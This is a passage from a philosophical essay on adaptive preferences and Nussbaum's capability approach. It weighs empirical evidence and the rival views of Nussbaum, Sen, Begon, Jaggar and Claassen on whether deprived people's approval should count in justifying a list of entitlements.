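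The reasons teenagers gave for leaving are some evidence of adaptation, though limited. Burchardt reports that non-disabled teenagers more often chose positive reasons from a list, such as wanting to earn and become independent. Those with learning difficulties more often chose reasons such as "I have always taken it for granted" or "My teacher advised me to leave". They sound more like Mohammed than like someone who weighed the options and preferred work. But Burchardt also grouped needing to earn with the negative reasons, so the overall difference mixes lowered expectations with lack of money.

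The teenagers made these choices in 1986. Snee and Devine (2015), in *Taking the next step*, note that most young people in the UK now stay in education or training after finishing school, although class and gender still shape the paths they take. The same influence may now affect which course a teenager picks, which is harder to detect than leaving school.

### Moral approval

Evidence about approval is most relevant to the Bela who thinks women should eat last. The best surveys are about domestic violence, and have asked women in many countries whether a husband is justified in beating his wife for reasons such as neglecting the children or going out without telling him. Some of the women who say yes are themselves beaten by their husbands.

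Women's survey answers about intimate partner violence have changed quickly. Rachael Pierotti's *Increasing Rejection of Intimate Partner Violence* (2013) compared surveys from twenty-six countries during the 2000s and found that women became more likely to reject such violence in twenty-three of them. Rising education, urbanisation, access to media and the arrival of a younger generation explained less than half of the change, which occurred among women of all ages. Pierotti argued that international norms against such violence were spreading.

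*The Power of TV* (Robert Jensen and Emily Oster, 2009) followed households in 180 Indian villages between 2001 and 2003, a period in which cable television reached 21 of the villages. Many popular programmes showed urban families in which women had more education and freedom than the viewers did. Compared with women elsewhere, women in the villages that got cable became less likely to say that beating a wife was acceptable and less likely to prefer sons. They also reported more say in household decisions and had fewer children. Attitudes in these villages had not been changing faster before cable arrived, which makes it less likely that the changes were part of an existing trend.

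Some women may only have learned which answer educated people approve of. The fall in births is harder to explain that way, since it is a change in behavior. But neither project shows that deprivation produced the women's original approval of violence. They may have learned it from their parents, as their husbands did, without ever having wanted something better and given it up. Violence itself may also not have fallen, even if approval of it did.

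### Adapting on purpose

Some people who seem to have lowered their expectations are fully aware of what they are doing. In 2012 and 2013, an interviewer spoke to forty-two people in three Turkish cities. One was a poorly paid factory worker in Konya whose employer had not given him the legally required health insurance. When asked what would make health care easier to get, he said he would like a relative or close acquaintance who worked at the hospital.

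He still wanted insurance, though it would be easy to conclude that he had stopped caring about it. He explained that his boss would sack him if he insisted, that no union was active at the factory, and that a government inspector would take a bribe and leave. A friend at the hospital was therefore the most useful thing to hope for.

A poor woman in Diyarbakir said that her most pressing problem was her husband's unemployment, although she was unemployed too. When the interviewer asked about swapping roles, she said that people would gossip and ask whether her husband was a man. She depended on her neighbours in hard times and could not risk falling out with them. She may also have believed that men should be the breadwinners, but her dependence on her neighbours could explain her answer without that belief.

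The economist Bina Agarwal similarly argues that women in South Asia who resist their husbands covertly avoid open conflict because it is dangerous, not because they fail to see their own interests. We cannot infer from her examples, or from two people out of forty-two, how common deliberate adaptation is. But these cases show that the same behaviour can come from a changed desire or from a plan, and that asking a few more questions may reveal which.

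Psychologists who work on self-determination theory would go further and doubt whether deprived people fully accept such values. In this theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, people need autonomy, competence and close relationships. They can follow a norm to avoid punishment, to avoid guilt, or because they have made it their own. They have fully internalised it only in the last case. According to *Adaptive preferences versus internalization in deprivation* (2024), the capability approach assumes that full internalisation is possible in deprived conditions, while self-determination theory assumes that it is not.

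If the psychologists are right, a woman in Bela's position who defends eating last is partly acting out of fear or guilt, and we might expect her to eat more when nobody is watching. If capability theorists are right, she might eat last even when unobserved, and feel that she was living as she should. Researchers could test this, provided they don't define "full internalisation" as requiring freedom from deprivation, which would assume the answer. It would also help to specify the kind of deprivation. A woman who is short of food but respected at home may be better able to form her own values than a well-fed woman whose husband controls everything she does.

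### How common adaptation is

David Clark reviewed the evidence from development studies in 2009 and concluded that it "only provides limited support for the adaptation argument" and is not always easy to interpret (quoted in LibreTexts). He also thought that research in which poor people discussed their own values and circumstances showed they were as capable of rational judgement as anyone else. The later German results support his caution as far as happiness is concerned.

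Nobody has a credible figure for the share of deprived people who have adapted. The evidence is strongest for educational and occupational aspirations, and reasonably good for choices about staying in school. In both cases, the link between past disadvantage and lower aims is clearer than the reason for it. People who fall into poverty mostly stay less satisfied. Those born into severe poverty might well adapt more, but the long-running surveys provide little evidence about them. Many women have approved of domestic violence, but their approval has been less fixed than one might expect of a deeply held value. This evidence supports the modest claim that some deprived people adapt, but it is far too limited to justify assuming that a particular contented person has done so.

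No one knows either how often researchers mistake a constraint for a preference, as Serene Khader has warned they can. To find out, they would have to remove the constraint and see what people did. For example, if the factory in Konya offered insurance to anyone who asked, with no risk to their jobs, researchers could see how many workers had really preferred to rely on a friend at the hospital.

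## How a capability list works as a yardstick

An interviewer had to ask several questions to learn that the factory worker in Konya still wanted health insurance. An assessor using a capability list would check whether he could get health care if he needed it. That depends on his employer and the hospital, so his claim would not be weakened by answers that reflect what he has stopped hoping for.

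Judging a society this way takes five steps:

1. Choose the capabilities that everyone should have.
2. Specify what each one means in the society concerned.
3. Set a threshold for each, meaning a minimum level below which a person is wronged or deprived.
4. Find out who falls below it.
5. Decide what to do about the shortfall.

People's present approval has no role in some of these steps and a large one in others.

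### Choosing the capabilities

In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) lists ten freedoms she considers so central that a life without them would not be worthy of human dignity. We can't derive such a list from the facts of human nature, because most of what people can learn to do doesn't belong on it. Her example is whistling "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on one's head, which is harmless but unimportant. Cruelty comes naturally to people, but we don't think a child is deprived if her upbringing stifles it.

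| Capability | Being able to... |
|---|---|
| Life | live to a normal age |
| Bodily health | be healthy, well fed and decently housed |
| Bodily integrity | move about freely, be safe from violence, and make sexual and reproductive choices |
| Senses, imagination and thought | use an educated mind, and speak and worship freely |
| Emotions | love, grieve and feel justified anger, without crippling fear |
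| *Practical reason* | form a view of the good life and plan one's own life critically |
| *Affiliation* | live with other people and have their respect as an equal |
| Other species | live in relation to animals, plants and nature |
| Play | laugh and enjoy leisure |
| Control over one's environment | take part in politics, own property and seek work on equal terms |

According to Nussbaum, practical reason and affiliation organise the other capabilities. Practical reason does so because planning a life means choosing among the other capabilities and deciding how to use them. Both also affect how a society should provide the rest. If people are well fed but have no say in what they eat, they are being looked after like infants. Giving people jobs isn't enough if their employers treat them with contempt.

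Present approval does not decide what goes on the list. Nussbaum thinks that the quality of the arguments for an item should settle the matter, not the number of its supporters, because existing preferences may be distorted. (Sen gives no list because he thinks that the people concerned should make such choices.)

### Skills and the conditions for using them

An internal capability, in Nussbaum's terms, is a developed skill or disposition, such as the ability to read, to think critically about politics, or to speak in public without fear. A combined capability is an internal capability plus the outside conditions for using it. Combined capability is the goal for every item on the list.

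A journalist in a dictatorship has the internal capability for political speech, but censorship deprives her of the combined capability, so she needs a change in the law. Some Indian states have the opposite problem. They let anyone take part in politics but do badly at providing the schooling and health care that poor people would need to do so. The distinction between internal and combined capabilities isn't sharp, because people usually acquire a skill by using it and may lose it if they can't.

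By looking at internal capabilities, an assessor can also take account of some effects of adaptation. Nussbaum counts Vasanti's new self-confidence and freedom from her old fear among her internal capabilities. By the same reasoning, Burchardt's imaginary Mohammed, who could go to university but has never thought of it, may lack an internal capability that Henrietta has. An assessor who checked only the fees and entry requirements would miss this. But the assessor can't treat every refusal as proof of a missing internal capability, because then no refusal could count as a free choice. If Mohammed knows what a university offers, can seriously consider going, and still prefers the family business, he has the capability and has chosen not to use it.

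### Specifying the items and setting thresholds

The capability of "being able to be adequately nourished" doesn't specify how much food an official should provide. Nussbaum leaves such details to each nation's constitution, courts and legislature, and accepts that nations will reasonably differ. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, she suggests that a right to free speech that suits Germany might be too restrictive for the United States.

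Each nation also sets its own thresholds, within limits. If a threshold is too high, no country can reach it, and if it is too low, people can reach it and still live without dignity. Nussbaum wants something "aspirational but not utopian". *Nussbaum's political liberalism*, a paper about the threshold, examines her claim that every nation currently falls short. That claim is compatible with the threshold being achievable, since a country can fail to do what it could have done.

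Nussbaum thinks that for some capabilities, only equality is adequate. Giving women half as many votes as men would insult them, however much they could achieve with those votes. She thinks religious freedom must also be equal, and that schooling may have to be equal or nearly so. But she doubts that dignity requires everyone to have the same type of house, as long as everyone has a decent one. The threshold is only a minimum, and she takes no position on how a society should treat inequalities above it.

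She leaves open whether poor countries should have the same thresholds as rich ones. Lower thresholds would seem disrespectful to people who happen to be born in poor countries. The same thresholds would require rich countries to pay part of the cost, and might deny nations the right to decide some things for themselves.

Present approval plays a part in both steps, because citizens and their representatives make the decisions. This makes the procedure more democratic but less definite. *Public Reason and the Central Human Capabilities* (2025) discusses the philosopher Iris van Domselaar's objection that societies might interpret an "adequate" level very differently, and that Nussbaum gives no test for which interpretation is correct.

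The objection is more serious where people have adapted. Suppose most citizens think four years of school is plenty, and their legislature sets the threshold there. A girl who leaves after four years then doesn't count as deprived. If boys get eight years, Nussbaum can object that the girls are not treated as equals. If everyone gets four, she has to argue that four years is too little for a life with dignity, and the citizens may disagree.

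### Finding out who falls below

Assessors have to look at each person separately, since a household with enough food overall may still include someone like Bela who doesn't get enough. They usually can't observe a capability directly, so they infer it from what people do. Nussbaum herself takes high turnout in Gujarat as a sign that people there are able to vote. It is harder to infer that someone lacks a capability, because a person who stays home on election day may have been unable to vote or may not have wanted to.

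It also matters whether a capability will last, a point Nussbaum takes from Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit's book *Disadvantage*. When Vasanti was living on a loan from her brothers, she had opportunities for work and health care, but her brothers could have demanded the money back or turned her out of the house at any time. A later loan from the Self-Employed Women's Association gave her security, because she could keep up the payments as long as she worked regularly. Feeling secure would not have been enough. Nussbaum writes that a government that bewitched its citizens into believing they were safe would not have given them security.

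A capability list is an endorsement-independent standard, meaning that how people's situation is assessed doesn't depend on whether they now approve of it. Bela falls below the threshold for nourishment whether she resents eating last or defends it. Her testimony is still evidence, since she knows better than any surveyor what she ate yesterday.

### Preferences for and against the listed items

Suppose a country is deciding whether to guarantee every girl an education, and the women on both sides want what they are used to. Some support the guarantee because they grew up with schools and take them for granted, while others oppose it because they grew up without schools and think that girls belong at home.

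In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum proposes that social choice should disregard a habituated preference against having an item on the capability list but count an equally habituated preference for having it. This appears unfair because it discards preferences on only one side.

Part of her defence is that the listed items matter in themselves. People who are used to going without schooling still have a claim to it, just as people who don't mind being hungry still have a claim to food.

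Nussbaum also argues that preferences for the listed items tend to develop in one direction, as knowledge does. Women who learn to read don't want to go back, and neither did the women in Andhra Pradesh. She says such stories would be implausible in reverse. If the preference for literacy were merely a habit, we would expect people to lose it as easily as they gained it.

Some women do return to the veil or give up a job for life at home. Nussbaum replies that these women have changed what they do, but have not usually asked the state to take the choice away from everyone. She gives the example of Hamida Khala, a Muslim woman who regretted giving up the veil but fiercely opposed making it compulsory in Pakistan.

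The argument about learning is weaker than it looks. People who get used to a second car don't want to give that up either, and the endowment effect, which Nussbaum uses against welfarists, could explain both cases. She also concedes that the pattern fails for one item on her list, relations with other species. People can get used to living close to nature or to living without it, so she is less confident that this item belongs on the list.

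The rule therefore rests mainly on the moral claim that the items matter in themselves. If that claim is right, the asymmetry is less strange, because a guarantee that lapsed whenever people were used to going without would fail those who had gone without the longest. Nussbaum gives the favourable preferences a supporting role, so they do not have to create the entitlement. She includes them partly because a political system is more likely to last if it secures things people want once they know them.

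The rule applies only to choosing basic entitlements. Once people have the capabilities, they may act on any preferences, including mistaken ones, as long as they don't harm others.

### From a shortfall to a policy

Nussbaum holds that when someone falls below the threshold for a capability, the government owes that person more of that capability and can't make up the difference with something else. A woman whose government bans her religion has a complaint even if she is rich, healthy and safe.

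Sometimes a government seems unable to provide everything on the list at once. Poor parents in India may feel they have to keep their children out of school because the family needs the children's wages to survive. Nussbaum calls such a choice tragic because every option wrongs someone, and she thinks a government should look for a way to prevent it. The state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a free midday meal worth more than the wages the children lost. She credits the programme with nearly eliminating illiteracy there, and India's Supreme Court later made the meal mandatory in all government schools.

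Where no such solution is available yet, governments should at least move people closer to the threshold. They may also start with capabilities that help to secure others. Access to credit was one such capability for Vasanti, whose loan let her earn a living, take part in politics and stay away from her husband.

This still leaves hard decisions about money. Mark Stein, in *Nussbaum: A Utilitarian Critique*, objects that Nussbaum's theory requires society to spend enormous sums on people who would benefit very little. For example, a year's treatment might bring one severely ill man slightly closer to the threshold for health, while the same money could teach a thousand adults to read. Nussbaum can say that all of them have claims and that it is wrong to leave any unmet. But she doesn't give a formula for dividing the budget, and she accepts that her approach does not assign final weights.

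As with Bela's meal, the government should aim for capability, not functioning, because respecting people means letting them decide how to use their opportunities. Nussbaum mentions the Amish, a Christian group in the United States who think it wrong to take part in political life. They can support everyone's right to vote, but compulsory voting would violate their beliefs. So what people now approve of matters again at this last step, where it determines how they use each opportunity.

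There are exceptions. A government may require children to go to school, because they will need an education to have the capabilities of adults. Nussbaum also says that a government must treat people with respect, not merely offer them the option. She imagines a state that gives every citizen a penny, which they can hand back in exchange for respectful treatment or keep and be humiliated. That would be unacceptable even if some people preferred the penny. Almost everyone who uses the approach would also prohibit slavery, even if a majority favoured it and the slave had signed a contract.

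She makes no exception for adults' health, although the philosopher Richard Arneson, who also uses the approach, would let governments push people into healthier lives. She leaves most questions about hard drugs, organ sales and dangerous sports to ordinary politics.

### Two villages

Imagine two villages, Hilltop and Riverside, each with 1,000 adults. An aid agency surveys three of the listed areas: education, health and bodily integrity.

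| | Hilltop | Riverside |
|---|---|---|
| Average life satisfaction (0 to 10) | 7.8 | 6.1 |
| Cannot read a short letter | 40% | 15% |
| No clean water within a 30-minute walk | 35% | 10% |
| Not safe from violence at home | 10% | 30% |
| Average of the three shortfalls | 28% | 18% |

Hilltop is clearly ahead on satisfaction, but Riverside is ahead if the agency gives the three shortfalls equal weight. An agency that could afford to help only the worse-off village would choose Riverside if it ranked them by satisfaction and Hilltop if it ranked them by shortfalls.

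The second ranking depends partly on the weights, because Hilltop does worse on reading and water but better on safety. If safety counts two and a half times as much as each of the others, the villages tie: 40 + 35 + (2.5 × 10) and 15 + 10 + (2.5 × 30) both come to 100. If safety counts for more, Hilltop is ahead. The agency's staff can all accept that Riverside is doing better even if some think safety should count the same as the other two and others think it should count double. Sen recommends using ranges of weights in this way, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

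The ranking also depends on the thresholds. Suppose Hilltop's council piped water into 60% of homes and did little for the rest, while Riverside's council spent most of its money on public pumps. If the threshold for water changes from a source within a 30-minute walk to a tap at home, 40% of adults in Hilltop and 70% in Riverside fall below it. The average shortfall becomes 30% in Hilltop and 38% in Riverside, so Hilltop now ranks higher, although nobody's water supply has changed.

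These averages also don't show how many people are deprived of something. In Hilltop, the same 400 people might account for all three shortfalls. In Riverside, each shortfall might affect a different group, 550 people in all. Hilltop would then have fewer deprived people, but many of them would be deprived in more than one way. Only the satisfaction figure reflects how well life is going for people above the thresholds.

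Hilltop's higher satisfaction might mean that its people have adapted to dirty water, or that they are happier because fewer of them are beaten at home. The agency should want to know which explanation is right, but the 350 people who lack clean water have the same claim to it either way.

Nussbaum would not add up the shortfalls, since she denies that different capabilities can be measured on a single scale. She would say that neither village gives its people what justice requires, and that everyone below a threshold has a claim. Changing the weights does not affect these claims, but changing a threshold does. The 600 people in Riverside who have clean water nearby but no tap at home have a claim to a better supply under the second threshold for water, but not under the first.

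## Where the list gets its authority

Whoever writes the list decides whether anyone has a claim to water at all, and whoever sets the threshold for water in Riverside decides whether 600 people there have a claim to a better supply. Bela's approval of eating last can't take nourishment off the list, so something other than her approval must justify including it. A villager who is told that her life falls short of a Chicago professor's list is entitled to ask for that justification.

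### Between welfarism and platonism

Nussbaum places her answer between two extremes. Subjective welfarists count all existing preferences equally and want politics to follow the total. Platonists, as she uses the word, think that people's wants play no part in justifying a claim that something is good, so a sound argument for a thing can justify overriding any number of people who don't want it. (She isn't sure that Plato himself was a platonist in this sense.)

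Nussbaum thinks each side is partly right. Welfarists want to respect people, and platonists know how often power and greed shape what people want. But a welfarist has to say that Jayamma's wages should stay as they are because she accepts them. A platonist could work out what was good for the women of Andhra Pradesh without caring that they welcomed the changes in their village.

The philosopher Thomas Scanlon comes close to platonism. He argues that satisfying a desire matters to the quality of a life for only two reasons: it may bring pleasure, and the desire may point towards something good. In the first case the pleasure has value, and in the second the thing desired does, so the desire itself adds none. Nussbaum replies that people actively reach out for things, and she thinks that respecting them includes giving their desires some weight. By her own account the disagreement is narrow.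 For Scanlon, the fact that people everywhere want to play is at most a clue that play is good. Nussbaum also counts it as one reason governments should make room for play.

### Reflective equilibrium

Nussbaum's main argument for the list starts from moral judgements, not desires. She uses Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium. Someone using it begins with the judgements she is surest of, sets out a theory, and checks whether the two fit. Where they don't, she revises whichever she has less reason to keep, and continues until her views are coherent.

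The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* gives the example of the conviction that rape damages human dignity. A theory that counts only satisfied preferences fits this conviction badly, because it must either weigh the rapist's preferences or find some reason to leave them out. A theory on which everyone has a claim to bodily integrity fits it well, and can also correct other judgements. A man who is certain that rape is wrong but thinks of wife-beating as a private matter may find he can't explain the difference, and change his mind about the beating.

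This method depends on somebody's judgements, but it doesn't need the approval of the people whose lives are being assessed. Nussbaum calls her argument a first step because a full justification would compare the list with every serious rival, and she doubts that anyone will ever complete that comparison. She also knows that some people's starting judgements are poor. According to the encyclopedia, she therefore relies on people with varied experience who have tested their judgements against competing ones.

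### Two roles for informed desire

Nussbaum considers desire at a second stage, and only in a corrected form that she calls informed desire. This is roughly what people want when they know about the alternatives, meet as equals, and are neither frightened nor desperately poor. Their approval under these conditions is informed endorsement.

It serves first as evidence about what belongs on the list. Early versions included little about property, which Nussbaum regarded as merely a means to other ends. Teaching in an American law school, she had come to associate talk of property rights with attacks on redistribution. She then found that women in India cared intensely about holding land in their own names and inheriting equally with men. She decided that her thinking had been muddled and gave property a prominent place. The item on other species came from Scandinavian participants in her project,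 who said that no life without a relationship to nature could be fully human. Some South Asian participants disliked animals and thought the item was a romantic flourish when people were suffering, but Nussbaum kept it.

Informed desire also gives the list limited support, for two reasons. The first is stability: political principles are hard to justify if citizens won't go on supporting them out of conviction, and what informed people want helps indicate whether they will. The second is the respect for people's wants that Nussbaum urged against Scanlon. If most people, over a long period, did not want the listed capabilities, there might still be arguments that these were good for them, but an important political reason for guaranteeing them would be gone.

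Desire gives the list only limited support. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* quotes a 2004 reply to a critic in which Nussbaum says that "the independent moral argument must take priority". When that argument conflicts with what people want, she allows that the majority may be wrong. In the two cases above, desire led her to promote one item and add another. The division over animals made her less confident in an item, but she kept it on the list.

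### The one-way argument

The obvious problem with appealing to desire at all is that any government that has run the schools for forty years can point to citizens who want what it taught them to want. Nussbaum raises this objection herself, and much of her answer depends on the direction in which preferences change.

Nussbaum takes from Elster the test of whether a preference reverses when the person's circumstances do. Someone who prefers the city while living in the city, and the country while living in the country, has adapted, and another move would reverse the preference again. Preferences that come from learning don't reverse this way. A woman who finds out that a well is contaminated doesn't start liking the water again when she moves back next door to it. Nussbaum relies on this distinction when she claims that people who gain a listed capability don't want to go back. Even Jayamma,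 whose life had changed the least, had learned to make demands on the health service and the government.

Like Hamida Khala, women who return to the veil change a functioning but keep the capability, so Nussbaum doesn't count them as counterexamples. A counterexample would be women who had experienced the full range of capabilities and then chose, with full information and no intimidation, to deny them to all women. Iran is the hardest case for her, because some women there with that experience apparently did campaign for restrictions on all women. She thinks it extremely unlikely that they foresaw and wanted such a repressive regime, and adds that the regime has not been stable.

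Nussbaum published her claim about stability in 2000, when the Islamic Republic was about two decades old, and it lasted for at least another twenty-five years. This does not quite refute her, since she means stability that rests on conviction rather than force. But a frightened population and a convinced one can look much the same from outside, so her claim is hard to check. Her point about foresight also needs care, because if women who vote for restrictions always turn out to have been misinformed, no vote could count against the argument. It would be fairer to say in advance how much voters must know and how safe they must be, and then accept what they decide.

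Whether people want to give something up once they have it is also a poor test of whether it belongs on a list. Men who have power over their wives seldom want to lose it, and slave owners rarely asked to go back to doing their own work.

The better evidence is that people wanted these things in the first place. Women who had never learned to read took it up gladly, although habit should have made them indifferent. The endowment effect might explain why they wouldn't give it up afterwards, but not why they welcomed it. So their desire for literacy at least didn't come from what they were used to. Nussbaum thinks that human beings have some wants which culture can weaken but not remove, and quotes the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus's remark that no argument will convince a hungry man that he isn't hungry. She admits that aggression may be just as deeply rooted, which is why she won't derive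 the list from human nature.

Nussbaum's evidence of one-way change leaves a further gap, because it concerns what women come to want for themselves. A list of what everyone is owed also depends on people wanting these things for others, and the evidence on that is much less encouraging. She illustrates the gap with "Haimanti", a story Rabindranath Tagore wrote in 1913. A young husband loves and respects his educated wife. He sees that his family's cruelty is destroying her health and knows he could simply take her away, but he does nothing, and she dies. Nussbaum doubts that there is a better self underneath his habits.

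### Why every procedure contains values

Nussbaum complains that Brandt's method has values built into it, and she thinks the same is true of any procedure worth accepting. If she is right, replacing the list with a fair procedure for correcting people's preferences, and accepting whatever it produces, would still rely on built-in values.

Nussbaum's best example is again the videos from the Self-Employed Women's Association. Lila Datania, a vegetable seller who worked on them, said that women who saw others like themselves doing something new gained the confidence to try. So the videos changed what viewers thought they could do, as well as giving them facts. But violent pornography can also change how women see themselves, and a neutral rule, such as "show people the video and then ask what they want", would treat the two alike. Nussbaum distinguishes them by appealing to the value of self-respect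 and economic independence.

The economist John Harsanyi faced the same difficulty as a welfarist. He wanted policy to follow people's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Vasanti, who was terrified of her husband, was presumably not in that state, but that judgment requires a view about how much fear is too much. Harsanyi also excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, because he held that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards others. Nussbaum points out that this exclusion is not welfarist.

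Nussbaum admires the philosopher Jean Hampton's test for whether one person is exploiting another's love, which involves treating both people as having equal worth and considering their legitimate interests. But applying the test to a marriage requires knowing whether the chance to look for a job is one of those interests, and Nussbaum uses the list to decide that.

Nussbaum is right that every acceptable procedure assumes some values, but it doesn't follow that each one assumes all ten capabilities. Rules against ignorance, intimidation and desperate need draw on education, bodily integrity, equal respect and perhaps a few others. Once people have these, an investigator can ask them about play, property or animals with an open mind, which is more or less what Nussbaum did. The investigator can't ask about education and safety in the same way, because the procedure discounts people's answers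 until they have both.

### The circularity objection

Begon sets out a more general objection that includes this problem. Nussbaum draws support for the list from the agreement of people whose preferences are reliable. But she also seems to treat a preference against a listed item as unreliable because of its content. If so, nobody whose preferences she counts as reliable could disagree with the list, and their agreement would be no evidence for it.

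Nussbaum has two defences. First, her conditions for reliable judgement concern knowledge, safety and respect, and do not include accepting the list. When people who met these conditions disagreed about animals, she did lose confidence in that item. Second, informed agreement is only a secondary support, so the moral argument would still stand if that agreement were worthless. But the more she relies on this second defence, the closer she moves to platonism. And since she sides with the moral argument when the two conflict, it is unclear how much informed disagreement would ever be enough to remove an item from the list.

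The moral argument raises the same question of whose judgements count. In *Reasoning About Well-Being* (2006), the philosopher Alison Jaggar asked whether Nussbaum was covertly assuming her own moral authority. Someone has to decide which intuitions and desires are mistaken, and in Nussbaum's method she seems to be the one who decides. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Jaggar also criticised her for paying too little attention to unequal power. Nussbaum did draw on discussions in women's groups that aimed at equal dignity and freedom from hierarchy, but a professor who writes up such a discussion has more say over the result than a villager who took part in it.

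Jaggar wanted the list's justification to depend more on fair procedures. Whoever designed the procedures would still build values into them, but participants could object to how the discussion was run, and its results could surprise the designer.

### Begon's repair

Begon follows Jaggar's suggestion in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, which replaces the requirement that people value the central capabilities with a requirement that they have had them. If a woman who never had the chance to earn a living says that economic independence doesn't matter, she has not given us a reason to take it off the list. Her view would count if she had had that chance.

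Bela has never had enough to eat, so her belief that women should eat last doesn't count against the item on nourishment. Suppose she then spends five years in a household where everyone gets an equal share, comes home, and still argues that girls have no claim to one. On Begon's reading, Nussbaum would still treat her view as unreliable because of what she prefers, whereas Begon's own test would now count it. Begon's test is an improvement because it lets informed people's rejection of an item count as evidence.

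A smaller circularity remains, because deciding whether Bela may speak against an item requires already knowing that it is one of the capabilities people need to have had. Begon answers that a list is always provisional and reflects what people of the time can reasonably expect. Sixteenth-century villagers who had what their century could offer were reliable judges of what their contemporaries were owed. The widows of 1944 may have been no hungrier than the villagers, but they were not reliable judges, because they had been denied what the twentieth century could offer. A group could therefore start from widely shared judgements about what matters, give people those things, and revise the list in the light of what they say, so the circularity is not vicious.

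The test is still lopsided, because people who have never had a listed capability may speak for it but not against it. Begon defends this by arguing that we shouldn't abandon widely shared judgements on the word of people who never had the opportunity. But a professor who learned to read at five also lacks relevant experience, since she has never lived as an adult in a community that manages by speech and memory. The ideal witnesses would have lived both ways. Many people have done so with paid work, but few have done so with literacy, because hardly anyone who can read forgets how.

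It also matters what "having had" a capability means. Begon says in one place that a preference is unreliable if the person formed it while lacking a central capability, and in another that it is unreliable only if she has never experienced that capability. These conditions give different results for a woman who became severely paralysed at thirty and now thinks that mobility isn't essential to a decent life, because she formed that view without the capability but after years of having it. Begon holds that people with such conditions should not be able to veto capabilities that everyone else considers central, and doubts that many of them reject the value of mobility anyway. Yet this woman knows better than most people what life is like with and without mobility, and her opinion could count as evidence without giving her a veto.

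Brief or grudging exposure to a capability raises a similar problem. If a husband lets his wife take a job for a month while the neighbours jeer, she has hardly had a real opportunity to work. Somebody has to set a threshold for how long and how secure the job must be to count as one. There is also no informed dissent to consider under Begon's test where nobody has ever had the capability.

### Sen's case for public reasoning

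Sen objects to theorists choosing a single list of capabilities without public discussion and treating it as complete and fixed for every society. He doesn't object to lists as such, and in *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005) he mentions several capabilities that any assessment of a society would probably have to consider, such as being well nourished, free from disease, educated, and able to take part in public life.

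Amartya Sen has a practical and a democratic reason for opposing a fixed list of capabilities. In the abstract of *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), he compares a "fixed and final" list to a mausoleum. The right items and weights depend on the list's purpose, so an official measuring poverty in a district may need a different list from a lawyer assessing human rights. Theorists also can't know in advance what citizens will come to understand and value, and a list that ignored this would deny citizens a say in what they are owed.

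Sen's objection to a fixed list does not quite apply to Nussbaum's, since she has revised hers. Their disagreement matters most when a public discussion goes against an item on the list, because Nussbaum would give the moral argument priority, while Sen says that theory should not displace the discussion.

Letting the public decide requires discussion, not just a poll. *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'* (Jansson, 2016) explains that Sen wants people to test their values against the views of others in different positions. In Sen's analogy, everyone on Earth agrees that the sun and moon look the same size, but their agreement reflects only where they are standing. Similarly, parents who all think four years of school is plenty should hear from people who had eight. Sen also insists that the discussion extend beyond national borders, which helps when most people in a country share a blind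 spot.

Sen can deal with adaptation without a canonical list, but his approach depends heavily on how well actual discussions work. *Amartya Sen as a social and political theorist* (2023) criticises him for an idealised picture of public reasoning that neglects the sociology of democracy. Women who eat last may have little or no say in those discussions.

Jansson objects that the procedure isn't neutral either. Sen values open discussion before any discussion has taken place, so he must also value whatever people need to take part. He also wants people to examine their values critically and choose for themselves, which rules out other ways of deciding what matters, such as following tradition, a religious text or a grandmother's advice.

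Sen needs more than a thin account of autonomy, which takes no view about what people should choose. On a thin account, a smoker is autonomous if, on reflection, he wants to want to smoke. A thoroughly adapted person can pass that test too. Jansson's example is the prisoner in *Life of Brian* who hangs in chains and praises the Romans for it. To say that something has gone wrong with the prisoner, Sen needs a thicker account that also considers how people are living when they form their values, and this commits Sen to a view about what is good for them.

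Jansson is right that Sen's procedure contains values, as Nussbaum would have predicted. But Sen may not have to think an examined life is better for everyone who leads it. He might favour discussion because it lets people who disagree settle fairly what they owe each other, and a woman can bring her grandmother's advice to a meeting as easily as her own conclusions. He couldn't then say that she would live better if she questioned that advice. Jansson is sympathetic to the procedure and thinks Sen could admit its values without making it less attractive.

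### Claassen on philosophers and voters

If both methods start from values, the case against letting philosophers write lists looks weaker. In *Making Capability Lists*, Claassen (2011) defends the practice by separating two worries that critics tend to treat as one. The first is that a philosopher at a desk may get the list wrong. She can address this by studying public debates and social research as well as consulting her own judgement. The second is that she may have no right to impose the list. This worry arises only if she tries to bypass the democratic process, and Claassen argues that writing a list does not do that, because she offers it to her fellow citizens, who can reject it.

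He goes further and claims that philosophers who write lists respect democracy more than the critics who tell them not to. Those critics need a theory of democracy themselves to say which procedures are fair and who may take part. He also notes the irony that a philosopher who carefully connects her list to actual debates may attract more political criticism than one who doesn't, presumably because she seems to be speaking on the public's behalf.

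Byskov (2017), in *Democracy, Philosophy, and the Selection of Capabilities*, replies that defenders of this position overestimate how much philosophical theorising is needed to select capabilities, and suggests that philosophers look for ways to strengthen democratic procedures instead. That may be good advice, but it doesn't affect Claassen's main point that a claim can be correct before anyone has voted for it. A legislature that decides girls need no schooling may have the authority to pass the law and still be wrong about what girls are owed. Nussbaum can say the same, because she distinguishes justifying a list from enforcing it.

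### If informed people rejected an item

Nussbaum's list includes the right to seek employment on an equal basis with others. Women in many countries, all of them educated, safe and well fed, might live both with and without this right, and most of them might then deny that women are owed it. They would be rejecting the claim for everyone, not just choosing to stay at home themselves. The positions differ more about these women than about Bela as she is now.

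| | Bela, who has never had enough food, approves of eating last | Informed women reject the right to seek work |
|---|---|---|
| Platonist | Irrelevant to her claim | Irrelevant to the claim |
| Nussbaum | Does not count against the item | Weakens the case, but the moral argument could still prevail |
| Begon | Does not count, since she lacks the experience | Counts, and if widespread could remove the item |
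| Sen | One view for public discussion to examine | A reason to reconsider the item in further discussion |
| Claassen | Evidence for the philosopher to consider | Citizens may refuse the item, and may be mistaken |

None of these accounts treats Bela's present approval as settling her claim to food, so in that sense the standard is independent of endorsement. But only the platonist can ignore the informed women completely. For Nussbaum, Begon and Sen, informed endorsement helps justify the list, though they disagree about how much. Claassen's philosopher has to take that endorsement seriously as evidence, even if she ends up disagreeing with the women.

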